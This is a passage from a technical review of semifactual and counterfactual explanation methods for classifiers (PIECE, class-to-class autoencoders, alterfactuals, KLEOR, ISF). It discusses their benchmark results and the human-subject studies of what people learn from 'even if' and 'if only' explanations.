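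For a counterfactual, PIECE makes all the replacements in step 5. For a semifactual, it stops when the next replacement would change the label.

Step 3 uses a hurdle model, which treats whether a neuron fires separately from how strongly it fires. ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, so a single smooth curve would fit them badly. The model is

p(x) = 1 − θ if x = 0, and p(x) = θ × f(x) if x > 0.

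Here θ is the share of contrast-class images in which the neuron fires, and f is the distribution of its activations in those images. Kenny and Keane fit several standard distributions to each neuron's activations and keep the one that fits best. They group the training images by the classifier's predictions rather than the true labels because they want to model what the network has learned, including its mistakes.

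An activation can be exceptional in four ways. F(x) is the share of the neuron's non-zero activations that are no higher than x.

| Activation in the query | Exceptional if |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1 − θ < 0.05 |
| Above zero at all | θ < 0.05 |
| Unusually low, but above zero | θ × F(x) < 0.05 |
| Unusually high | (1 − θ) + θ × F(x) > 0.95 |

Suppose a neuron fires in 97% of contrast-class images, with a mean activation of 2.0 when it fires, but its activation for the query is 0. A zero has a probability of only 3% in the contrast class, so it is exceptional. If the neuron's weight for the contrast class is 0.5, PIECE sets the activation to 2.0, which raises the contrast class's score by 1.0. If the weight is negative, PIECE leaves the activation at 0. PIECE would also leave it at 0 if the neuron fired in only 90% of contrast-class images, because a zero with a probability of 10% would not be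 exceptional.

The rule in step 5 uses the neuron's weight for the contrast class but not its weight for the query's class. If the weight for the query's class is 0.8, setting the activation to 2.0 raises that class's score by 1.6, and the query moves away from the boundary. A PIECE explanation can therefore include a feature that both classes share as if it distinguished one class from the other.

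PIECE can also replace one exceptional value with another. It takes the expected value from f, which covers only the images in which the neuron fires. If a neuron fires for the query but in only 2% of contrast-class images, PIECE sets it to the average from those 2%, although a normal value would be zero.

One of Kenny and Keane's semifactuals shows a 9 with a loop so open that it resembles a 4, yet the network still labels it 9. The stopping rule tests the altered activations, which the final image only approximates. An image this close to the decision boundary should therefore be classified again before anyone relies on it.

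### PIECE's counterfactuals

Kenny and Keane first compared PIECE's counterfactuals with those of other methods. Min-Edit searches the GAN's latent space and stops as soon as the label changes, and its constrained version also penalises distance from the query. CEM produces pertinent negatives, and Proto-CF guides the search towards a typical example of the contrast class. The MNIST test used 163 images: 60 that the network classified correctly, 62 that it only just got right, and all 41 that it got wrong. The CIFAR-10 test used 60 images, half of them misclassified.

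The table gives three measures of plausibility. Confidence is the classifier's average confidence over 1,000 runs with neurons switched off at random. Distance is how far the image's activations are from those of the nearest training image. IM1 uses two autoencoders, one trained only on the new class and one only on the old class. It is the first autoencoder's error in rebuilding the image divided by the second's, so lower is better.

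| Method | Confidence, MNIST | Distance, MNIST | IM1, MNIST | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | Distance, CIFAR-10 | IM1, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 1.48 | 1.17 |
| Constrained Min-Edit | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| CEM | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.13 | – | – | – |
| Proto-CF | 0.53 | 1.02 | 1.28 | – | – | – |
| PIECE | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.17 | 1.15 |

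PIECE had the best score on every measure, and all its leads were statistically significant except a narrow one on IM1 for CIFAR-10. All three CIFAR-10 scores on IM1 are above 1, which means that the autoencoder for the old class reconstructed the images better than the one for the new class. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 images, including PIECE's, still resembled the old class more than the new one.

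In another test, Kenny and Keane trained a simple classifier on each method's MNIST counterfactuals alone. With PIECE's images, the classifier reached 69% of the accuracy it had with the real training set, compared with at most 44% for the other methods.

However, Min-Edit stops at the boundary between two classes, where a confidence of about 0.5 is expected, while PIECE makes all its replacements, which can take the image far into the new class. In *Learning Analogies between Classes to Create Counterfactual Explanations*, Ye, Leake and colleagues (2024) later ran PIECE on the 41 misclassified digits with and without a stop at the boundary. The distance from the nearest training image was 0.411 for the full version and 1.029 for the stopped version, almost the same as Min-Edit's 1.066. Most of PIECE's advantage on this measure therefore came from moving further into the new class. On IM1,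 the stopped version did better (2.2) than both Min-Edit (3.9) and the full version (3.0), so PIECE's choice of neurons may still help.

A semifactual has to stop before the boundary, so PIECE cannot gain plausibility there by moving deep into another class.

### PIECE's semifactuals

The semifactual experiment used the 60 correctly classified MNIST digits. Kenny and Keane scored each semifactual by its L1 pixel distance from the query and treated larger distances as better. They compared PIECE only with the two versions of Min-Edit, because CEM and Proto-CF cannot make semifactuals.

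In the first test, each method modified the query image as far as it could without changing the label. PIECE's images ended up significantly farther from the query than those of the other methods. In the second test, PIECE made only 25%, 50% or 75% of its replacements, and the other methods moved the same distance in the network's activations. PIECE changed the pixels significantly more than the other methods at every stage.

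This was a weak test of whether the images were good semifactuals. The measure gives higher scores to larger changes, which puts Min-Edit at a disadvantage because it is designed to make small ones. Kenny and Keane also found that PIECE's semifactuals became less plausible by the confidence and distance measures as they moved farther from the query, though IM1 did not change significantly.

Together with the rerun by Ye and colleagues, this suggests that plausibility is lowest near the boundary. An image that changes from a typical 9 to a typical 4 has to pass through shapes that people seldom write, and PIECE places its semifactuals among those shapes. But the evidence is indirect, because the rerun used misclassified digits and the semifactual experiment used correctly classified ones.

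### Interpolating between two classes

PIECE is also slow because it has to search for latent codes. *Generating Counterfactual Images* (Zhao, Leake and colleagues, 2022) replaces most of this search with two autoencoders. The first is an ordinary VAE with an encoder f and a decoder f′. The second, a class-to-class autoencoder, learns how the features of one class typically differ from those of another.

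To explain a query s, the method samples several typical differences between its class and the contrast class. It subtracts each one from f(s), decodes the results, and keeps the image closest to the query in pixels. This image, t, is the guide. The explanation comes from a point on the line between the query and the guide:

explanation = f′((1 − λ) × f(s) + λ × f(t)).

Since f(t) is f(s) minus the sampled difference, λ is the fraction of that difference the method applies. A small λ usually gives a semifactual and a large one a counterfactual.

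The value of λ at which the label changes varies from query to query, so each generated image must be classified to tell whether it is a semifactual or a counterfactual. Suppose that the guide for the toy 7 is a 1 with no bar and a foot of 0.5, and that the features are the stroke, bar and foot themselves. The 7's lead over the 1 is then 2.6 − 4.6λ, so the label changes at λ = 0.57, and the image at λ = 0.5 is a semifactual. If the query's bar were at 0.6 instead of 0.9, the lead would be 1.4 − 3.4λ, and the image at λ = 0.5 would be a counterfactual.

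The method uses the classifier for almost nothing except that check. Zhao and colleagues present not needing access to the classifier's weights as an advantage. But, as with He and Gori's swaps, the images do not depend on which features the classifier uses. Two classifiers that give the query the same label would get the same series of images for a given contrast class, and only the point where the label switches could differ.

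Zhao and colleagues tested their method on the MNIST digits that PIECE's classifier had misclassified. It took 0.11 seconds per image, while PIECE took 26 seconds with the query's latent code already computed and 126 seconds without it. Its images were about as similar to the queries as PIECE's were. Zhao and colleagues expect their simple VAE to struggle with larger, more realistic images. They tested only counterfactuals, but note that semifactuals could be made in a similar way.

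### Aiming for the boundary

PIECE replaces whole activations, so its last image before the switch may still be some way from the boundary. If the query leads by 2.6 and the replacements reduce the lead by 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, PIECE stops after two of them with a lead of 0.7. A search can get closer by aiming for the boundary directly. Let p be the probability of the query's class, p′ that of the contrast class, and r the total for all the other classes. The search looks for the latent code that

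minimises (p′ − p)² + r² + k × (distance from the query),

where k sets the weight of the distance.

Without the distance term, the search would aim for an image to which the classifier assigns equal probabilities for the two classes. The squared difference is almost flat near the boundary, so the distance term pulls the result slightly back towards the query, making it a semifactual. Adding m × (p′ − p) to the sum gives more control. If only the two probabilities mattered, m = 0.2 would lead to 55% for the old class and 45% for the new one, while m = −0.2 would reverse them and give a counterfactual.

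The r² term matters when there are many classes. Without it, the top two digits might have probabilities of 20% each while the other eight share the rest, and the image might not resemble any digit.

The route can also pass through a third class. When Ye and colleagues gradually changed one latent variable to turn an image of a 1 into a 9, the image became a 7 on the way. A search can avoid this by checking points along the route and replacing any that decode to a third class with a nearby point that does not.

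A search like this finds an image close to the decision boundary, but it does not control which features change. A 7 that is one step away from becoming a 1 may have a fainter bar, a longer foot and a different slant, and the user may not have been wondering about any of these.

### Generating alterfactual images

Mertes and colleagues built a generator for alterfactuals, which change an image's irrelevant features as much as possible while staying at the same distance from the classifier's decision boundary. Alterfactuals count as semifactuals only if the definition of a semifactual doesn't require it to move closer to that boundary.

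The generator takes an image and some random numbers and returns a new image. Its training minimises the sum of four terms:

- **Realism.** As in other GANs, a second network scores images as real or generated. Here it also receives the intended class, so an image has to look like a realistic member of that class.
- **Classification.** The term grows if the classifier's output for the new image differs from its output for the original.
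- **Similarity.** The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns of brightness and roughly follows human judgements of similarity. A lower SSIM is better here, since the image should change a lot.
- **Distance from the boundary.** The term is |s(x) − s(a)|, where x is the original, a is the alterfactual, and s estimates the distance from the boundary.

Calculating the true distance to a deep network's decision boundary is impractical. Mertes and colleagues therefore train a support vector machine, a linear classifier, to predict the network's decisions from the activations of its penultimate layer. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so the distance to it from any point is easy to compute. Because this distance has no sign, an image equally far away on the wrong side of the boundary would score just as well, but the classification term rules out such images.

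They tested the generator on a network that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers in small greyscale pictures with 96.7% accuracy. The alterfactuals changed the shoes' colour or the width of the boot shaft, while counterfactuals from the same kind of generator added or removed the shaft. They also trained alterfactual generators for other images without the boundary term, so that the method would not need access to the network's activations.

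| Images | Boundary term | Label unchanged | SSIM with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boots and sneakers | Yes | 96.2% | 0.32 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | No | 95.9% | 0.425 |
| Faces with masks worn correctly or not | No | 84.3% | 0.091 |
| The same faces in greyscale | No | 48.9% | 0.002 |

In the greyscale faces, almost everything except the mask changed, but the label stayed the same in fewer than half the cases, in a task with only two classes. The changes outside the mask, or small changes within it, evidently did affect the classifier, although Mertes and colleagues take the images as a sign that everything except the mask is irrelevant to it. The large drop in SSIM was not useful, because most of the images were not alterfactuals.

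It is unclear how much the missing boundary term contributed, because Mertes and colleagues did not run the same images with and without it. The results on digits were good without the term, and the greyscale face classifier was trained only briefly. They built the method for two classes, and for more they suggest training a separate model for each class against all the others.

### Choosing a real image

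The oldest semifactual methods search the training data for an example with the same label as the query, rather than generating one. The result is plausible because it is a real example. In the table, q is the query and x is a candidate of the same class.

| Method | Chooses the x that |
|---|---|
| KLEOR (2006) | maximises similarity(x, n), subject to similarity(q, x) > similarity(q, n) |
| Local-region (2009) | minimises the probability of the query's class in a simple model fitted around q |
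| Most distant neighbour (2023) | maximises same(q, x) / F + difference(q, x) / largest difference |

In KLEOR, n is the nearest example of another class. The method looks for a same-class example close to n, and the condition stops it from choosing one on the far side of n. KLEOR has two other versions. One drops the condition, and the other also favours candidates that lie between q and n on many individual features.

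The local-region method fits the examples around the query with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. It then picks the neighbour in the query's class whose prediction under this model is least certain.

The most distant neighbour method, from Aryal and Keane's 2023 survey, scores candidates on one feature at a time. F is the number of features, same(q, x) is the number on which the two examples agree, and the second fraction measures how far they differ on the chosen feature. Suppose the candidates for the toy 7 are the three semifactuals described earlier: the 7 with a faded bar, the 7 with a full foot, and the farthest 7. The first two each agree with the query on two of three features and show the largest available change in the other, so each scores 2/3 + 1 = 1.67. The farthest 7 differs from the query on all three features, so it scores 0 + 1 = 1. The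 method's name is slightly misleading, because a candidate with a large change in one feature can score higher than the candidate farthest from the query overall.

The most distant neighbour formula works if the features are meaningful, but on raw pixels it would select something like the nearest neighbour. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so almost any two 7s differ by close to the maximum at some pixel. The second fraction is then near 1 for most candidates, so the result depends on the first, which is highest for the image that agrees with the query on the most pixels. Applying the formula to concepts would avoid this problem.

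Photographs pose a further problem for all three methods because two real pictures of the same species usually differ in pose, lighting and background as well as in the feature of interest. A generated image can keep those fixed, but with a retrieved image the user has to work out which difference matters.

### Whether semifactuals need counterfactuals as guides

Some of these methods use a counterfactual to guide the search for a semifactual. KLEOR starts from an example of another class, and PIECE and class-to-class autoencoders move towards one. Others search within the query's own class. Aryal and Keane tested whether counterfactual guidance helps, using four methods of each type. Besides the methods above, they included a version of DiCE adapted to produce semifactuals, Kenny and Huang's gain-based method S-GEN, and DSER, which explains why a model should decline to make a prediction.

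They used five measures: distance from the query, plausibility, sparsity (few changed features), robustness (similar queries get similar semifactuals), and confusability (how easily the result could pass for another class). For two of these, the table gives medians over the seven datasets, calculated from the published scores. Higher is better for both. A sparsity of 1 means one changed feature, and 0.1 means ten.

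| Method | Counterfactual as guide | Distance | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-GEN | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Class-to-class autoencoder | Yes | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| DiCE | Yes | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Local-region | No | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Most distant neighbour | No | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| KLEOR | Yes | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| PIECE | Yes | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| DSER | No | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Aryal and Keane concluded that whether a method uses guidance does not determine how well it performs. The most distant neighbour method had the best average rank over all five measures, followed by the class-to-class autoencoder and the local-region method, so unguided and guided methods alternated in the top three. No method did well on every measure. The class-to-class autoencoder ranked first for robustness and second for distance, but last for sparsity and seventh of eight for confusability. Most distant neighbour ranked first for confusability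 and second for plausibility, but fourth or fifth on the other three.

The overall ranking depends on which of the five measures count, and weighting them differently could change it. Confusability penalises semifactuals that lie close to another class, although KLEOR and PIECE are designed to find such semifactuals. Plausibility is measured as the distance to the nearest training example, which favours methods that return real examples.

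All seven datasets were tables, mostly about credit, income and health, and Aryal and Keane leave open whether the result extends to images. There are good reasons to doubt that the ranking does. They had to rebuild PIECE for the test, fitting curves to the columns of a table instead of a network's activations. The rebuilt version changed very few features and stayed close to the query, whereas the image version had done best in its own test by producing semifactuals far from the query. The measures also mean something different for images. A single change that a person would call simple can give a 784-pixel image a very bad sparsity score.

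A counterfactual identifies features that can change the label, but a good semifactual may involve a different feature, one that a user wrongly expects to matter. This more general finding does not depend on tabular data, so it may also hold for images. Testing that would require running both kinds of method on the same image classifier with the same generator.

### What pixel distance rewards

Kenny and Keane's experiment on semifactual images relied on L1 pixel distance, which is a poor measure of a semifactual's quality. They adopted the view that bigger changes are better from earlier work on tabular data, and illustrate it with a person who would be refused a loan even if their salary tripled. Tripling a salary is a large change to one meaningful feature, but L1 distance adds up the changes in every pixel, so it cannot distinguish a large change to a meaningful feature from many small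 changes.

Suppose a 7 has a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and 3 wide. Moving the stroke 3 pixels to the side turns 60 white pixels black and 60 black pixels white, an L1 distance of 120. Adding a foot 9 pixels wide and 2 tall changes only 18 pixels. Moving the stroke is more than six times as large a change by this measure, but most people would already expect it not to change the label. Adding the foot is more informative because it makes the 7 look more like a 1.

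A faulty generator can inflate pixel distance. PIECE's final image comes from a GAN that reproduces the query only approximately, and every reproduction error adds to the distance. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect can be. The average SSIM between PIECE's counterfactuals and the queries was 0.74 when an accurate latent code was available, but 0.56 when PIECE had to search for the code. The poorer match is a defect in a counterfactual, but it would probably improve a semifactual's score on Kenny and Keane's measure. Reproduction error probably does not explain why PIECE beat Min-Edit, since both used a GAN, but it makes the absolute distances hard to interpret.

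PIECE also changed the pixels more than Min-Edit did when both had changed the network's activations by the same amount. This could mean that PIECE's edits were easier to see, or that more of each edit had little effect on the classifier.

A better test would first check that the final image keeps its label, then subtract the differences between the query and the GAN's copy of it. It would count changes in recognisable features and ask people, before they see the classifier's answer, whether they expect the label to change. If they expect a change and the label stays the same, they have learned something from the image, even if few pixels differ.

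### Recent image methods

Few new methods for generating semifactual images seem to have appeared in 2025 and 2026. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) covers semifactuals but focuses mainly on which explanations people prefer. New work on images still mostly produces counterfactuals. For example, *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution method to find the region to change, then combines a pruned adversarial gradient with a diffusion model. This makes it possible to explain ordinary classifiers without an adversarially robust one.

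There is no obvious technical obstacle to making semifactuals with diffusion methods. Any method that guides an image towards a contrast class could stop just before the label changes, and one that edits only a chosen region could limit the change to one part of the image. It is harder to decide which of the many possible edits that leave the label unchanged is worth showing.

The choice can be easier with medical images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* uses counterfactuals for scans labelled healthy because explanations that mask parts of an image locate tumours well but are less useful when the classifier has found none. Suppose a search altered such a scan step by step and produced an image with a patch that a radiologist would call a tumour, while the classifier still labelled the scan healthy. That semifactual would expose a dangerous error that the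 final counterfactual would hide, because its new label would be correct.

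## What people learn from each kind of explanation

Experiments on people measure at least four outcomes that flip rates and pixel distances do not: which explanation people prefer, how much they trust the system, how well they predict what it will do, and how well they do the task themselves. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. For example, someone may like a counterfactual of a 7 and trust the classifier more after seeing it, yet still be unable to predict how the classifier will label the next digit.

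### "If only" and "even if" in psychology

McCloy and Byrne (2002), in *Semifactual “even if” thinking*, were the first to compare systematically how counterfactual and semifactual thoughts affect people. They gave 367 students in Dublin a story about an Olympic runner with a sprained ankle who has to choose between two legal painkillers. The runner takes the older drug, suffers its known side effects, and misses a medal by a tenth of a second. The students rated, from 1 to 9, how much the choice of drug led to the failure and how much they would regret it.

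The experiment varied two things, with three versions of each, so it had nine groups of about 40 students. Some students read that athletes who took the newer drug had no side effects, some read that those athletes had the same side effects, and some read nothing about those athletes. Before giving their ratings, some students completed a thought beginning "if only", some completed one beginning "even if", and some did neither.

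| Condition | Choice of drug as a cause | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Newer drug had the same side effects | 4.26 | 4.08 |
| No information about the newer drug | 5.25 | 5.73 |
| Newer drug had no side effects | 6.23 | 6.78 |
| Completed an "even if" thought | 4.82 | 5.29 |
| Completed no thought | 5.67 | 5.88 |
| Completed an "if only" thought | 5.23 | 5.36 |

Information about the newer drug moved the causal ratings by about one point in each direction. Completing an "even if" thought also lowered them, but completing an "if only" thought did not raise them. The common summary that "if only" strengthens a perceived cause and "even if" weakens it therefore holds only for the students who read about the newer drug's effects. McCloy and Byrne suggest the sentence task was too open. A student could write "if only I hadn't sprained my ankle", which has nothing to do with the drug.

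An explanation of a classifier is more like the information about the newer drug, because it gives both the alternative and its outcome. According to McCloy and Byrne, people understand such a statement by keeping two possibilities in mind. For a counterfactual of the toy digit, these are a 7 with a bar and a 1 without one, so the label seems to depend on the bar. For a semifactual, they are a 7 without a foot and a 7 with one, so the foot seems not to matter. This conclusion about the foot can be wrong, because adding the foot brings the toy 7 much closer to being classified as a 1.

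The experiment gives a reason to expect these effects from explanations of image classifiers, but it does not demonstrate them, because it involved neither images nor a classifier.

### Learning to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues tested whether seeing the regions that their search swaps between two photographs can help people learn to recognise birds. Twenty-six graduate students of machine learning each completed about six short sessions. Each session covered two species, with nine training pictures and five test pictures.

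During training, participants received feedback whenever they chose the wrong species. In one version, they learned only that they were wrong. Another added a heat map, made with the attribution method Grad-CAM, that marked the region that mattered most for the predicted species. The third marked the regions that distinguished the bird from one of the other species. In the test, participants had no example pictures and no feedback.

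In two experiments, people scored higher with counterfactual regions than without explanations, but neither result is strong evidence. In the first, average test accuracy was 71.09% without an explanation, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 78.77% with counterfactual regions (guessing would give 50%). Each session had five test pictures, so the advantage of counterfactual regions over no explanation was less than 0.4 of a picture. That advantage reached a confidence level of only 87%, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only 51%, while researchers usually require 95%. In the follow-up, with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactual regions.

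The comparison also does not show what helped. Goyal and colleagues made the counterfactual feedback using a photograph of the other species in a similar pose, and comparing two well-matched birds may be useful even without marked regions. A review reproduced in *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of peer reviewing with language models, raises a similar objection to another user study of counterfactual images. The comparison group in that study saw unpaired pictures without enhanced contrast, so the counterfactual group's higher accuracy may have come from stronger contrast and not from the counterfactuals. A control group that saw matched pairs of real photographs would help settle such questions.

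Goyal and colleagues' test measures what people learned about birds, not what they learned about the network. A faithful explanation of a network can teach people an unreliable way to identify an animal. For example, if a network uses grass to tell malamutes from huskies, a faithful explanation will direct learners to the grass. They may then do well on photographs in which grass appears with the same breed, and badly on others.

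### Predicting the classifier

Mertes and colleagues directly tested how well people could predict the labels given by their classifier of ankle boots and sneakers. They randomly divided 131 people aged 18 to 29 into four groups. One group saw only the original pictures, while the others also saw alterfactuals, counterfactuals or both. Each person guessed the classifier's label for eight pictures and learned the answer after each guess. The classifier had mislabelled four of the eight, so somebody who always named the true class would score 50%.

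The two groups that saw alterfactuals predicted best. Accuracy was 0.79 standard deviations higher with alterfactuals alone than with no explanations, and 0.97 higher with alterfactuals and counterfactuals together. The same two groups scored 0.51 and 0.69 standard deviations higher than the group that saw only counterfactuals. Mertes and colleagues report no significant benefit from counterfactuals alone, or from adding counterfactuals to alterfactuals.

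Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.54 for counterfactuals, 3.65 for alterfactuals and 3.58 for both. Measuring satisfaction alone would therefore have missed the effect on prediction.

The groups also did not differ in how well they judged which features mattered to the classifier. The presence of a boot shaft and a raised heel counted as relevant, while the shaft's width and the shoe's colour counted as irrelevant. People without explanations already did well at this, probably because they know what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker. Mertes and colleagues chose these features with the help of LIME and SHAP, and they acknowledge that the features may not exactly match what the classifier uses. An earlier study by the same researchers, with an invented classifier and numerical features, had the opposite result: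 alterfactuals improved people's judgement of the features but had little effect on their predictions.

The prediction test may also have given away part of the answer. Participants saw the explanations while they guessed, and the generator makes an alterfactual look like a realistic member of the class that the classifier assigned to the original picture. If the classifier had mistaken a boot for a sneaker, the alterfactual might have looked like a sneaker. A counterfactual gives a similar clue, but it changes the picture much less, and the participant has to choose the class opposite to the one it resembles. Testing people on new pictures without explanations would show whether they had learned something general about the classifier.

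Counterfactuals may help more if they cover a range of values. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two kinds on tabular data. A point counterfactual gives one alternative value for a feature, while an interval counterfactual gives a range of values that would all lead to the other outcome with high confidence. For the toy digit, a point counterfactual would be "with the bar at 0.2, this would be a 1", and an interval counterfactual would be "with the bar anywhere below 0.2, this would be a 1". Compared with a control group, intervals significantly improved people's understanding of the model, but points did not. That difference in significance alone does not establish that intervals are better than points.

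*Improving understanding and trust in AI* cites a 2023 study by Delaney and colleagues, who asked people to make their own counterfactuals for images. Their changes were broader and produced more typical members of the other class. The smallest change that switches a label may therefore produce an image quite unlike the one a person would choose to explain that label.

Another option is to let users choose the change. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), an exploratory study of explanations for bird images, users could change an attribute of the bird and see the edited picture with the model's new prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the user has made a semifactual about a feature they already wondered about, whereas a program that chooses the edit has to infer what the user expects.

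### Confidence in a recommendation

The earliest tests of "even if" explanations used past cases instead of generated images, and Aryal and Keane describe three of them in their 2023 survey. Doyle and colleagues, who worked on medical decisions, wrote rules by hand for each feature and class to score how convincing each past case's differences from the query were. In their tests, semifactual cases gave better explanations than the three most similar cases. But in one test the researchers had to rewrite the rules halfway through to match what users found convincing, so the method was partly fitted to the people who judged it.

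Cummins and Bridge then showed people semifactuals from KLEOR, which needs no handwritten rules. People thought two of KLEOR's three versions gave semifactuals as good as those from Doyle and colleagues' method. Nugent and colleagues tested the local-region method and found that users were more satisfied with its semifactuals than with ordinary similar cases, and had more confidence in them.

The survey does not give the number of participants in any of these tests. The tests compared more extreme cases with other past cases, not with counterfactuals or with no explanation. They suggest that a more extreme case can make a recommendation more convincing, but greater confidence is desirable only if the recommendation is right. None of the tests shows that people became better at spotting a bad recommendation.

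### What people call useful

Kenny and Huang were the first to test semifactuals directly against counterfactuals with users of explainable AI. They recruited 15 people in the United States and showed each three accepted loan applications and three rejected ones. Each application came with both kinds of explanation, which participants rated for usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Loan decision | Semifactual | Counterfactual |
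|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Rejected | 2.60 | 4.53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. For an accepted applicant, the counterfactual only describes how they could lose the loan. Which kind of explanation people prefer therefore depends on the situation, and neither is more useful in general.

However, the study did not isolate the effect of the words "even if", because Kenny and Huang's method chose semifactuals that would benefit the applicant, while DiCE, which generated the counterfactuals, was not designed to do this. People might have rated a semifactual much lower if it described a change that nobody wants. Kenny and Huang let participants decide what "useful" meant, and they acknowledge that they measured only perceived usefulness. Participants did not have to act on an explanation or predict another loan decision.

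### Informative semifactuals

A plain semifactual does not explain why the change does not affect the outcome. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, March 2026) gives the example of Mark, who has a credit score of 550 and has just received a $20,000 loan. Mark learns from a plain semifactual only that he could have borrowed $65,000. An informative one adds that his credit score is good enough to support the larger loan.

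They call the loan amount the key feature and the credit score the hidden feature. As the amount rises, it does less and less to support acceptance. The credit score stays at 550, but its contribution grows and keeps the application on the accepted side. Aryal and Keane call this pattern a seesaw, and their method, ISF, looks for it as follows:

1. Choose one feature as the key feature.
2. Search for inputs that change this feature as much as possible and the others as little as possible. Each input must keep the query's class and be neither unusually rare nor unusually typical in the data.
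3. Draw a straight line from the query to each candidate and create ten inputs along it.
4. Use SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributes on its own to the prediction at every step.
5. Keep the candidate for which the key feature's contribution falls most consistently. The feature whose contribution rises most consistently is the hidden feature.
6. Repeat the process with every other feature as the key feature, and return the best result.

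The search in step 2 is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates. It keeps 50 candidates at a time and runs for 100 generations.

Step 5 measures consistency with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of steps with a rise − pairs of steps with a fall) / all pairs of steps.

Suppose the loan amount's contribution over five steps is 0.20, 0.15, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.02. The contribution falls in nine of the ten possible pairs and rises in one, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. ISF requires the key feature's τ to be below −0.3. τ ignores the size of the change, although the paper's formal definition uses the total change. A credit score whose contribution rose steadily from 0.100 to 0.104 would have a perfect τ of 1, but it could hardly explain why the loan was still approved.

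The method can also miss a real reason. In the toy classifier, the top bar keeps the digit a 7 when a foot appears. But the classifier only adds up its features, so the bar's contribution stays the same however long the foot grows, and no seesaw appears. A fixed feature can gain influence only in a classifier that combines features in more complicated ways.

Before building ISF, Aryal and Keane checked 10,300 of the best semifactuals that eight existing methods had produced from seven tabular datasets, and found the seesaw in 9,175 of them (89%). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those datasets have many features and one of them may well rise by chance. They do not report how often the seesaw appears in arbitrary changes that leave the class the same.

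They then ran ISF on 38,223 queries from five of the datasets and compared each result with the best one from the eight older methods. Almost all of ISF's semifactuals showed the seesaw on four of the five datasets, and ISF did better than the older methods on all five. It also changed fewer features on every dataset, and its semifactuals lay closer to their own class relative to the other class. On most datasets, they were farther from the query and closer to real examples. The seesaw result mainly confirms that ISF works as designed, and the other measures suggest that this doesn't make its semifactuals worse.

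### Testing whether people prefer the longer explanation

In the first of two user studies, 15 people each read 32 loan decisions, half of them acceptances and half rejections. For each decision, they chose which of two semifactuals was more useful, a plain one or one with the hidden feature added. They chose the one with the hidden feature 69% of the time for acceptances and 80% of the time for rejections.

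The addition can matter a lot. In one scenario, the bank has refused Cora, who is 57, a loan of $14,318. The plain explanation is that it would still have refused her if she had asked for $1,397. The longer one adds "because your Age is 57".

Both preferences were highly significant, but the test seems to have treated each person's 32 choices as independent. The longer version also contained everything in the shorter one plus a reason, and people may have preferred it simply for giving a reason, whether or not it was the right one. Adding a randomly chosen feature to some of the explanations would have tested this.

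In the second study, another 15 people chose between pairs of plain semifactuals that changed the same feature. One had a strong seesaw and a large change, while the other had a weak seesaw and a small change. People chose the one with the strong seesaw and large change in 69% of acceptances and 81% of rejections. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense a hidden factor even when the explanation does not mention it. A simpler reading is that people prefer larger changes.

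Like Kenny and Huang's results, these concern perceived usefulness, and they come entirely from studies of loan decisions. Participants had to choose between two semifactuals, so the studies cannot show whether a refused customer would find either useful. Aryal and Keane leave images to future work. An image version might read "even with a foot, this would still be a 7, because of its top bar". Producing this explanation would require a classifier whose score can be divided among recognisable concepts, since a hidden pixel would explain very little.

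### When "even if" protects a wrong decision

The drug experiment suggests how a semifactual could make a bad decision look beyond dispute. Students who learned that the newer drug had the same side effects felt less regret and saw the choice as less important. Similarly, Cora might conclude from the plain explanation that her refusal was inevitable and stop asking whether it was fair. Aryal and Keane warn about this danger. Even a true explanation can create it, because the bank's model could be wrong and still refuse her again.

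But the same semifactual also reveals what the model fails to respond to. A bank inspector might be alarmed that cutting a loan request by 90% makes no difference to the decision. The scan described earlier, which the model still labels healthy after a tumour appears in it, is a medical example. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* notes that other researchers have used semifactuals to look for bias and misleading patterns in models. The longer version of Cora's explanation helps in the same way, because it names her age, which she could challenge. But if ISF has picked the wrong hidden feature, the added reason could mislead her. Changing her age and running the model again would be a simple check.

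Insensitivity to a feature can also be desirable, as in Mertes and colleagues' example of a credit decision that ignores skin colour. But a single altered input shows only that the change made no difference to one applicant. The same change might matter to somebody closer to the decision boundary.

Whether a semifactual exposes or hides an error depends on whether the reader knows which features should matter. Most people know that a corner pixel should not affect how a digit is classified and that a tumour should affect a diagnosis. But a patient may not recognise the tumour in a scan, and would probably find the unchanged label reassuring.

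None of these experiments asked people to decide whether a classifier was wrong after seeing a semifactual. The closest evidence is the shoe study, in which the classifier mislabelled half the pictures, and people who saw pictures with unchanged labels were better at predicting its answers. Participants learned the correct label only after each guess, and the published accuracy figures combine the pictures the classifier got wrong with those it got right.
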